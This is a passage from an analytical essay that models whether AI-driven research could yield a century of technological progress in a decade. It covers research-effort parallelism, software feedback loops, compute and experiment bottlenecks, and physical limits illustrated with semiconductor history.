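With MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of λ, achieving a century of progress in a decade takes a 2,700-fold rise in research effort if effort grows steadily. That is over four times their headline figure, mainly because there is no initial jump and much of the research comes late, so the first five years would produce only about 22 years of progress. Doubling research effort every year, as they suggest, would produce about 81 years of progress over the decade. Their conservative scenario would produce about 280 years rather than over 300. None of these differences changes their conclusion, because ten million is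 still thousands of times more than 2,700.

Diminishing returns, the usual objection to forecasts like this, do not change how much research is needed here, because the target is whatever a normal century of research would achieve. A higher β means that a given amount of research improves technology less, but this lowers the target by as much as it holds back the decade's progress, so β does not appear in the equation. β would matter a great deal if the target were a fixed improvement, such as a tenfold rise in productivity.

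λ matters so much because a century of research happens mostly in sequence, while a decade has to fit the same work in side by side. Going ten times as fast takes ten times the effort if λ is 1, but 100 times if λ is 0.5 and 10,000 times if it is 0.25. The past growth rate of research matters less. With λ at 1, the 900-fold requirement would fall to about 380 if *n* were 3% and rise to about 2,300 if it were 5%.

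### How sure is λ?

Bloom and his co-authors assumed that λ was 0.75 rather than measuring it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by the economists Jones and Williams that suggests λ is above 0.5. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent duplication comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows, because the most able people become researchers first. Additional AI systems need not be less able than the first ones, so λ could be closer to 1 for them.

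On the other hand, thousands of copies of one AI model may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower λ. Some evidence from firms also points to a lower λ. Fort and colleagues estimate that when a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% in the late 1970s and by about 39% in the 2010s. If the whole economy responded the same way, λ would be between about 0.26 and 0.48. But they do not claim that their estimates show cause and effect, and one firm's patents are a poor guide to the economy because extra research can also happen in new firms. A range of 0.5 to 1 for λ seems reasonable, though lower values are possible.

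The forecast also assumes that λ stays constant, which is a deeper uncertainty. All the evidence comes from periods when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, but the forecast applies it to effort that more than doubles every year. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative in which λ falls as the number of researchers grows, because they run out of work that can be done in parallel. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, and they admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

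It is weaker than that note suggests. The 13-fold speed applies only at the end of the decade, when research effort peaks. If effort grows steadily until then, the average speed is about seven times normal, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out diminishing returns, which would reduce the total further.

By contrast, one alternative reading of Bloom's disputed evidence would make the forecast easier to meet. Suppose growth took more and more research only because regulation and other conditions got steadily worse each year, not because ideas became harder to find. Making a century's progress in a decade would then involve ten years of worsening conditions instead of a hundred. With λ at 0.75, the required rise in research effort would drop from 2,700-fold to about 190-fold. This assumes that faster invention does not itself worsen those conditions, for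 example by overloading regulators.

### From more computation to more research

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer ten-million-fold growth in research effort from trends in computation; no one has observed it. They estimate that, on current trends, the number of copies of a model that AI companies could run at a given level of ability would grow about 25-fold each year. A factor of 10 comes from more efficient models and a factor of 2.5 from additional hardware. They then treat each copy as a researcher. The conservative scenario uses the same method with slower growth.

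A more recent estimate of the trends is lower but still far above what the conservative scenario needs. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

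But if today's models cannot design a good experiment in some field, a million copies of them may not manage it either. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computation, and that much useful work might require those systems. The number of AI systems able to do that work would then grow more slowly than the amount of computation. Companies may also use the additional computation for other things, such as training new models or running simulations. If research kept a constant share of the computation, the growth rate would not change, but if its share fell from 10% to 1% over the decade, a ten-million-fold rise in computation would be only a million-fold rise for research.

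There are also reasons to expect the opposite. MacAskill and Moorhouse's method converts all progress into more copies, but companies could also make each copy smarter. They note that in some fields the best human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues. A few excellent AI researchers might achieve more than a huge number of average ones, and would duplicate less work.

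To test how much this uncertainty matters, suppose computation converts very poorly into research, with research effort growing only as the square root of computation. A hundredfold increase in computation would then yield ten times as much research, and the ten-million-fold increase would yield about 3,200 times as much. That is just enough for a century of progress in a decade if λ is 0.75, but far too little if λ is 0.5. The forecast can therefore hold if either the conversion is poor or λ is low, but not if both are true.

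The forecast's starting point, when AI can do almost all the mental work in research, is more fragile. If people still had to do a tenth of that work, and nothing could replace it, unlimited AI could raise total research effort only tenfold. With λ at 0.75, even a tenfold jump on the first day, followed by normal growth, would bring only about 36 years of progress in the decade. Growth rates in computation cannot show whether AI will take over the last tenth. All these figures leave out physical experiments and equipment, for which MacAskill and Moorhouse add a rough allowance.

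### Would a century of progress include new transistors?

*A* measures average productivity, not the number of great inventions. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar count seven general purpose technologies in the 20th century. If the ratio of such technologies to productivity growth stayed the same, a century's worth of growth in a decade would bring seven on average, with about an 83% chance of at least the five that the many-breakthroughs claim requires. With the merged count of three a century, the chance is about 18%.

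The ratio might not hold, because AI will speed up some fields much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could deliver an average century's worth of progress, even with none in medicine or particle physics. That makes that much progress easier to reach, but most of the breakthroughs could then come from a few related fields.

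It may not make the average much easier to reach either. Suppose people keep spending a tenth of their money on what the fast-moving fields produce, and nothing else improves. A thousandfold gain in those fields would then only double average productivity. Reaching the 3.5-fold rise that counts as a century of progress would take a gain of about 270,000-fold, and even that would not be enough if people spent a smaller share as prices fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this can happen, and give the example of agriculture, which became vastly more productive and now accounts for less than 1% of American output. To raise the average enough, the fast-moving fields would have to change how the rest of the economy works, as a general purpose technology does.

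Invention has already become more concentrated in information and services. Fort and colleagues report that manufacturers' share of American firms' breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, when firms in information, management and professional services held 66%. Software is useful in almost every industry, so this shift doesn't necessarily make inventions less widely useful. But many software inventions might improve one general purpose technology, the computer, rather than create several new ones.

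AI could also produce only refinements to existing technologies during the decade, which would count towards the average without adding any breakthroughs. The historical ratio applies only if AI is about as good at starting new technologies as at improving old ones.

Even a century of progress in a decade would not prove that progress would keep accelerating. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, productivity growth would climb from 1.25% a year to about 24% by the end of the decade. If research effort kept growing at the same rate, productivity growth would then settle at about 25%, so the change would be a very large one-off speed-up. If effort stopped growing, diminishing returns would cut productivity growth to about 3.5% within another ten years. Productivity growth would keep rising only if research effort grew by a larger percentage each year than the year before, which a software feedback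 loop might achieve.

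## Check whether faster AI research keeps speeding itself up

A technology can help to improve itself without improving at an ever faster rate. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet computing power grew at a fairly steady rate of about 60% a year, according to CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. AI that improves AI could also progress at a steady rate. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find.

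### Designers who run on their own chips

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined chip designers who were software, copied from human minds and running on the chips they designed. Each time the chips doubled in speed, the designers would think twice as fast, and their robots and customers would speed up too. He didn't consider this realistic, but he wanted a simple example of a strong feedback loop.

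Suppose the first doubling takes 24 months. The designers can then do the same amount of work in 12 months, then in six, and so on:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 ÷ (1 – 0.5) = 48 months

The total never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings it includes. Taken literally, this means the chips would become infinitely fast after four years. Physical limits would prevent that, but progress would accelerate until it reached them.

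This calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In reality, Moore's law came to need 18 times as many researchers over about 21 doublings, as Bloom and his co-authors found. The twenty-first root of 18 is 1.148, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the last (14% if the growth compounds continuously). Each doubling in the thought experiment would therefore take 1.148 ÷ 2 = 0.574 times as long as the one before:

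24 + 13.8 + 7.9 + 4.5 + … = 24 ÷ (1 – 0.574) ≈ 56 months

Diminishing returns on the scale of Moore's law would delay the limit by only eight months. They would prevent the acceleration only if each doubling took at least twice as much research as the last.

Setbacks would also matter less than one might expect. Yudkowsky considered a problem that takes the designers ten years of their own time to solve. If they were already running at 64 times human speed, only about eight weeks would pass for everyone else.

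### Why real chipmaking did not accelerate

Real chip designers think at the same speed whatever computer they use. To see how much the computers mattered, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or could use sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that chips would double in speed every 19 months in the first case and every 17 in the second, instead of every 18. He assumed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its engineers' computers, so computer speed was not what held up research.

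Ten years is between six and seven doublings, so his guess implies that each doubling of computer speed made chip research a little under 1% faster. But each new doubling took about 15% more research. Moore's law therefore continued because companies kept hiring more researchers, not because faster computers sped up the research enough to sustain it.

Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel. One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have linked many old computers at a modest cost, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. Even if he underestimated the effect, it would have to be more than 15 times his estimate to offset the rising difficulty of the research.

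In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that such loops were common and usually short-lived. Sets of tools sometimes improve one another quickly, he said, but no more than three such episodes in history had substantially raised the growth rate of the world economy. His example of a failure was Douglas Engelbart's project, begun in the 1960s, to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Yudkowsky thought the project failed because the tools did not make Engelbart's engineers fast enough to produce the next round of improvements.

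### When a software feedback loop accelerates

AI software is everything in an AI system except the hardware. It includes the training methods, the data and the programs that let the system use tools. A software feedback loop could be much stronger than the loop in chipmaking, because AI systems might eventually do all the research themselves rather than just give people better tools. It could also be quicker. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new hardware takes years to manufacture and install.

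Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a simple model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency. The same hardware can then run two copies, which together write two papers a month. Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how many papers each further doubling of efficiency takes.

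| Research needed for each doubling | Papers for successive doublings | Months for successive doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the last | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 0.63 |
| Twice the last | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| One and a half times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.71 |

The last column gives the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If each doubling takes *f* times as much research as the last,

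r = log 2 ÷ log *f*

When r is below 1, progress slows down. When r is exactly 1, software improves by the same percentage every month. When r is above 1, progress accelerates, and in the third example all the doublings would fit within eight months. Small differences in r matter a great deal near 1, as they do with the multiplication factor.

With *f* at 1.148, r for chip density was about 5. Forethought gives similar figures for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high. Chipmaking therefore had high returns to research, but its progress did not speed itself up because the feedback loop was too weak.

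One can combine the two conditions. Let the strength of the loop be the number of times research effort doubles when the technology doubles. Progress accelerates only if

loop strength × r > 1

For chips, Yudkowsky's guess implies a loop strength of about 0.012, which makes the product about 0.06. If AI does all the research, doubling AI's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same hardware can run, so the loop strength is 1 and the outcome depends only on r.

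Full automation would suddenly increase research effort, whatever the value of r. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though they say the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. But they assume that an expert AI researcher would need no more computation to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need so much computation for each step that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

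Even with r below 1, software could improve dramatically over the following year. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes 32 times as good in about ten months. Each doubling after that takes longer than the one before.

### What the estimates of r imply

Economists estimate r from research by people, because nobody can yet observe it with AI doing all the research. They compare how fast AI software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Efficiency usually means how little computation it takes to train a system to a given standard. In image recognition, for example, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

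The most recent estimates in the table come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field. The research group Epoch AI made the other estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Ho and Whitfill's figures, and Forethought reports Epoch's.

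| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
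| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for image recognition include values below 1. Forethought adjusted its own estimate twice, based on judgment rather than measurement. It first raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's initial training, then cut it to between 0.5 and 2 because the hardware would no longer be growing.

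Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They use the idea production function with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These values are the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates in three fields. In this model r is λ ÷ β, or about 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months.

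If r stayed at that level, a ten-million-fold improvement would take about 19 months. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, which has no software feedback loop, research effort takes ten years to grow by the same factor.

There are several reasons to expect a slower acceleration. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but it should be less than twice as fast because some work is duplicated. A lower λ would delay the acceleration without preventing it. With the same r, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 23 months if λ were 1, and after about 30 months if λ were 0.75.

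The tenfold figure also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. If that is right and hardware stopped improving, AI as a whole would advance only about five times as fast as today.

r cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to what software can achieve on fixed hardware. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software has to become about 360 times as good before the pace reaches ten times today's. With λ at 1, it has to become about 4,000 times as good. If AI software reaches its limit before then, the acceleration will end before the pace has increased tenfold. Forethought sees no reason why the limit should be just above human ability, but nobody knows where it is.

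The historical data could also be misleading. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly while people were making these discoveries. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, so r could be lower when computing power is fixed. But most estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Author counts measure research effort imperfectly, which could bias the result either way. Ho and Whitfill warn that the whole debate rests on data and assumptions that are "shakier than most people realize".

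### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power as well as thought. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*R* is the pace of software progress, *L* is the amount of thinking and *C* is the computing power for experiments, all relative to today. The weights of one half are a simplification. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, even unlimited thinking cannot fully make up for a shortage of experiments.

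Unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast if ρ is –0.2, four times as fast if it is –0.5, and twice as fast if it is –1. In each case, the acceleration would not last. As progress neared this maximum speed, extra AI researchers would add almost nothing, and diminishing returns would start to slow it down. Davidson quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of ρ exists.

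In the discussion of the post, Davidson accepted an argument that ρ is probably closer to zero than –0.2, because computing power per researcher has changed enormously, and if ρ were strongly negative, a shortage of one input or the other should already have nearly stopped progress. He thought this argument was weaker if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

The size of the experiments matters because more efficient software doesn't always reduce the computing power they need. If efficiency doubles, a company can train the same model with half the computing power, or a better model with the same amount. If small, older models are good enough for testing ideas, the company can run twice as many tests. But if a useful test has to resemble the company's newest model, each test takes as much computing power as before, and the number of tests stays the same.

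Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments have to grow that much. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. This suggests that small experiments can be informative about larger models, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out whether a new one works.

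AI researchers could also waste fewer experiments by looking for bugs before each run, stopping a run as soon as the answer is clear, and studying the results more thoroughly. These savings would probably raise the ceiling, though there is a limit to how much waste anyone can eliminate.

### Capability and efficiency

The estimates of r above assume that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, people do a shrinking share that never quite reaches zero. The model divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power). Acceleration requires both to improve quickly.

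If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything up. With unlimited AI, the largest possible increase in research is

(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)<sup>1/(1–σ)</sup>

The number σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If people do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is tenfold when σ is zero, as calculated earlier, and about 370-fold when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value. So a few remaining human tasks are a serious obstacle only if nothing can substitute for them.

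If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. They can't run any more automated researchers, so progress eventually slows because ideas become harder to find.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on each from recent data. The computing power needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, which is barely enough.

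Tadepalli estimates capability using the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Given the range of task lengths in METR's tests, this implies that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

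Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Progress accelerated in 49% of runs. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49% probability, because the result depends on which values one considers plausible. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs.

Estimates of efficiency progress differ by more than a factor of ten. One, based on the prices of AI models that anyone can download, has the computation needed for a given result falling 3.2-fold a year. Another counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of computing, and puts progress at about 9% a year. At that rate, efficiency returns would be about 0.1 and the loop would die out. This is probably too pessimistic, since AI companies already have very large computers on which the other improvements work. But it shows that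 past data could be very misleading if new discoveries depend on computing power that keeps growing.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes an acceleration look easier than it may be. It also gives little weight to AI systems that choose research directions better than any person could, which may make an acceleration look harder.

### Training time and data

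A large AI model can take three months or more to train. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would slow a feedback loop, but their scenario gives some idea. When software improves ten times as fast as today, it doubles about every two weeks. A new model would then have to be almost a hundred times as good as the previous one to justify three months of training, or companies would have to shorten training.

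Companies can shorten training by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. In an example from Forethought, a company whose training becomes 30 times as efficient could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. Companies could also improve existing models without training new ones from scratch, for instance by giving them better tools. If each training run is shorter than the last, training time slows the loop but doesn't stop it. If training runs can't get shorter than some minimum, then once they reach it, progress can keep speeding up only as long as each generation brings a bigger improvement than the one before.

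Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies increasingly let models attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and it may work for much of AI research. Biology depends more on slow and expensive real-world tests.

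### Has AI research started to accelerate?

AI companies have mostly reported how much of the work AI does, which doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. At Anthropic, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Chan and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite both figures.

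Anthropic based the second figure on 378 categories of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the ratings to estimate capability. If we still treat the 26% as the share of tasks that AI can do, the formula for remaining human tasks gives a maximum speed-up of about 2.2 times with σ at 0.61, and 1.35 times with σ at zero. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or much smaller, because AI is not unlimited and people have to check its work.

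METR's time horizon measures results rather than effort, and its growth has sped up. It doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

Automated research is unlikely to have started the faster trend, which began in 2023 or 2024, since AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. The rapid growth in research staff and computing power at the time is a more likely cause. According to an estimate that Tadepalli uses, software accounts for only 46% of the growth in time horizons, and computing power for the rest. On that estimate, software alone would have doubled the horizon about every 285 days.

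The most direct evidence on the strength of the loop comes from a 2026 study in which Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more human researchers or more computing power for training. Chan and colleagues, who summarise the study, conclude that the productivity gains so far are too small for this, but that newer systems are probably getting close. If r is 1.4, the loop strength has to exceed 0.71, which means each doubling of AI software must raise total research effort by at least 64%.

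Outsiders cannot check how close the companies are to this threshold. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how quickly their software is becoming more efficient and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. If software progress kept speeding up while staff numbers and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than a further rise in the share of code that AI writes.

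## Allow for experiments, factories and adoption

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is based mainly on how much thinking AI could do. Research also takes physical work, such as growing crystals, testing drugs on animals and building prototypes. An invention then needs factories that can make it and customers who can use it.

Suppose a project takes ten years, half of it thinking and half physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project still needs five years of physical work plus six months of thinking, so the whole is only about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the time is physical work and thinking becomes *s* times as fast,

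speed-up = 1 ÷ (*p* + (1 – *p*) ÷ *s*)

| Share of time that is physical work | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If physical work takes a tenth of the total time, thinking would have to be instant to achieve a tenfold gain, and with any more physical work that gain is impossible. The formula also applies only when thinking and physical work don't overlap. If people already do some of their thinking while an experiment runs, faster thinking saves even less time.

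Getting past this limit requires speeding up the physical work too. If thinking were instant and physical work went five times as fast, the half-physical project would go ten times as fast.

### Tasks that are essential and slow to improve

Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries that become productive very quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheap, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices. Spending shifts to whatever stays expensive, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

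Their formula for output has the same form as Davidson's for AI research, but it covers every task in the economy. The number ρ is again below zero, so plenty of one thing can't fully replace another. If ρ is –1 and nobody changes jobs, the formula gives the same results as the table above. Unlimited productivity in 90% of tasks would then raise output at most tenfold. If ρ is –2, the limit is about threefold. People could move into the remaining tasks, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

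In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year. They eventually do almost every task, yet growth stays steady. Automated goods make up only about a third of output because they have become so cheap, and workers earn the other two-thirds.

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses computing as its main historical warning. The fastest computers became about 10<sup>11</sup> times as fast after the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power stations improved only modestly in the same period, partly because physics limits how much heat an engine can turn into work. The article cites a study by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed American productivity growth.

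Aghion and colleagues then treat research itself as a set of tasks. In their model, if AI takes over some research tasks and then stops, technology reaches a higher level than it would without AI, but its growth rate eventually returns to where it was. If AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster but steady, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth accelerates without limit only if AI takes over every task and new ideas do not become too much harder to find.

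This last result depends on ρ being below zero. If ρ is exactly zero, so that tasks replace one another more easily, growth can explode before automation is complete. In one of their examples, this can happen when half of production tasks and half of research tasks are automated. But that example assumes mild diminishing returns, equivalent to a β of 0.5 in the idea production function. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values (β of 2.4 and λ of 0.75), and with each idea raising output in proportion, more than about three-quarters of each type of task would have to be automated.

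Aghion and his co-authors think ρ is more likely to be below zero. If it were above zero, ordinary investment in machines would be enough to make growth explode, even without AI.

The model does not settle whether a superintelligent AI could greatly improve physical work. In one version, intelligence raises productivity in physical tasks, so output explodes along with intelligence, while in another, physical productivity has a fixed ceiling. Choosing between them requires evidence about particular kinds of physical work.

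### What more intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, approaches the same problem from biology. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he suggests asking in the same way how much each task would gain from more intelligence. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
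- missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, since even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can today
- people, including laws, habits and governments, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight
- physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information

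Physical laws are the only absolute limits. Amodei expects the others to be severe at first and then loosen as AI systems find experiments that don't need live animals, build better instruments or help reform clinical trials.

He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because a great many projects could run at once.

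Clinical trials are the hardest case for this forecast. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei expects about a year for a very effective drug. If such a drug needed three successive attempts, it would take three years. Many drugs could be developed in parallel over a decade, but there would be time for only about three generations that each built on the last.

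The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay. But in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he wrote that he expects slower progress because he considers human imperfections and existing institutions and laws more of an obstacle than Amodei does. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, instead doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these limits cannot be overcome, when AI would be putting in many times more intellectual work than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

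The COVID-19 vaccines give some support to both objections. They show that institutions can move much faster in an emergency, but ordinary drugs still take years even though regulators now know a faster process is possible.

### How AI could speed up physical work

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to think that the need for experiments would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. AI systems could learn more from existing data and use simulations in fields such as materials science and biochemistry. If experiments were scarce, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing and analysing them. People could move from desk research to laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could later replace them. Mathematics and computer science need few experiments.

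These savings multiply. In the ten-year project, for example, the five years of physical work might consist of ten six-month experiments, run one after another. All the numbers are invented.

1. AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, which cuts it from five years to 18 days. The project now takes just over five years.
2. Better planning means that four experiments are enough. The project takes just over two years.
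3. Simulations replace two of the four. The project takes just over one year, so it is now about 9.5 times as fast as at the start.

Every step is plausible in some field, but the last one requires a simulation that researchers can trust, and building one often takes years of experiments. In the 1950s, for instance, nobody understood the surface of silicon well enough to simulate the MOS transistor reliably.

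Robots would help most where experiments wait for staff. A laboratory that runs 168 hours a week rather than 40 can do about four times as much work, but robots don't make cells in a dish grow faster. Robotics also lags behind other kinds of AI. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, a group of Google executives and researchers, noted in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) that progress had been slower in robotics than in knowledge work. A year later, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous as a very drunk person, though improving rapidly.

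MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mass production to make robots cheap, as it did with solar panels. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has fallen by about 27% for each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same path, a tenfold fall in price would take roughly a 150-fold rise in the number built. Somebody would have to build the factories first, so they expect a fairly gradual start. Growth would become explosive once robots could make more robots and the factories and power plants they need.

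Running more projects at once has a different effect from finishing each one sooner. Suppose AI lets laboratories start ten times as many projects, but each still takes ten years. The number finished each year would stay the same for ten years, then rise tenfold. This could satisfy the many-breakthroughs claim. But a cascade would still take ten years per step, because each project couldn't start until the one it builds on had finished.

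MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by raising the required increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This is the weakest part of their calculation. If half of research were physical work that AI could not speed up, extra thinking could at most double the pace, so the decade would bring no more than 20 years of progress. Their allowance is reasonable only if the extra thinking also makes physical work several times as fast.

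### Could AI have shortened the 24 years?

The history of semiconductors offers a rough check. The table sorts the years between the first transistor and the microprocessor by the main cause of delay. A year counts under ideas and design if people still had to work out a method or a design, under materials and manufacturing if they had one but couldn't yet make it work, and under demand and priorities if the obstacle was a lack of customers or of interest from managers. These assignments are judgments, and another reader of the same history could classify several years differently.

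| Step | Years | Ideas and design | Materials and manufacturing | Demand and priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction transistor, 1947–51 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Silicon transistor, 1951–54 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Integrated circuit, 1954–58 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Planar process, 1958–59 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MOS transistor, 1959–60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Microprocessor, 1960–71 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 15 | 4 |

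Shockley designed the junction transistor within weeks of the first demonstration, but crystals weren't good enough to make it until 1951. It is less clear what held up the integrated circuit. Kilby went from his notebook to a working circuit in only two months, which suggests that the idea had been missing, but he used diffused transistors that had only recently become available. Fairchild put off the planar process while it got its first products to market. To develop the microprocessor, engineers needed denser chips, and then a customer like Busicom.

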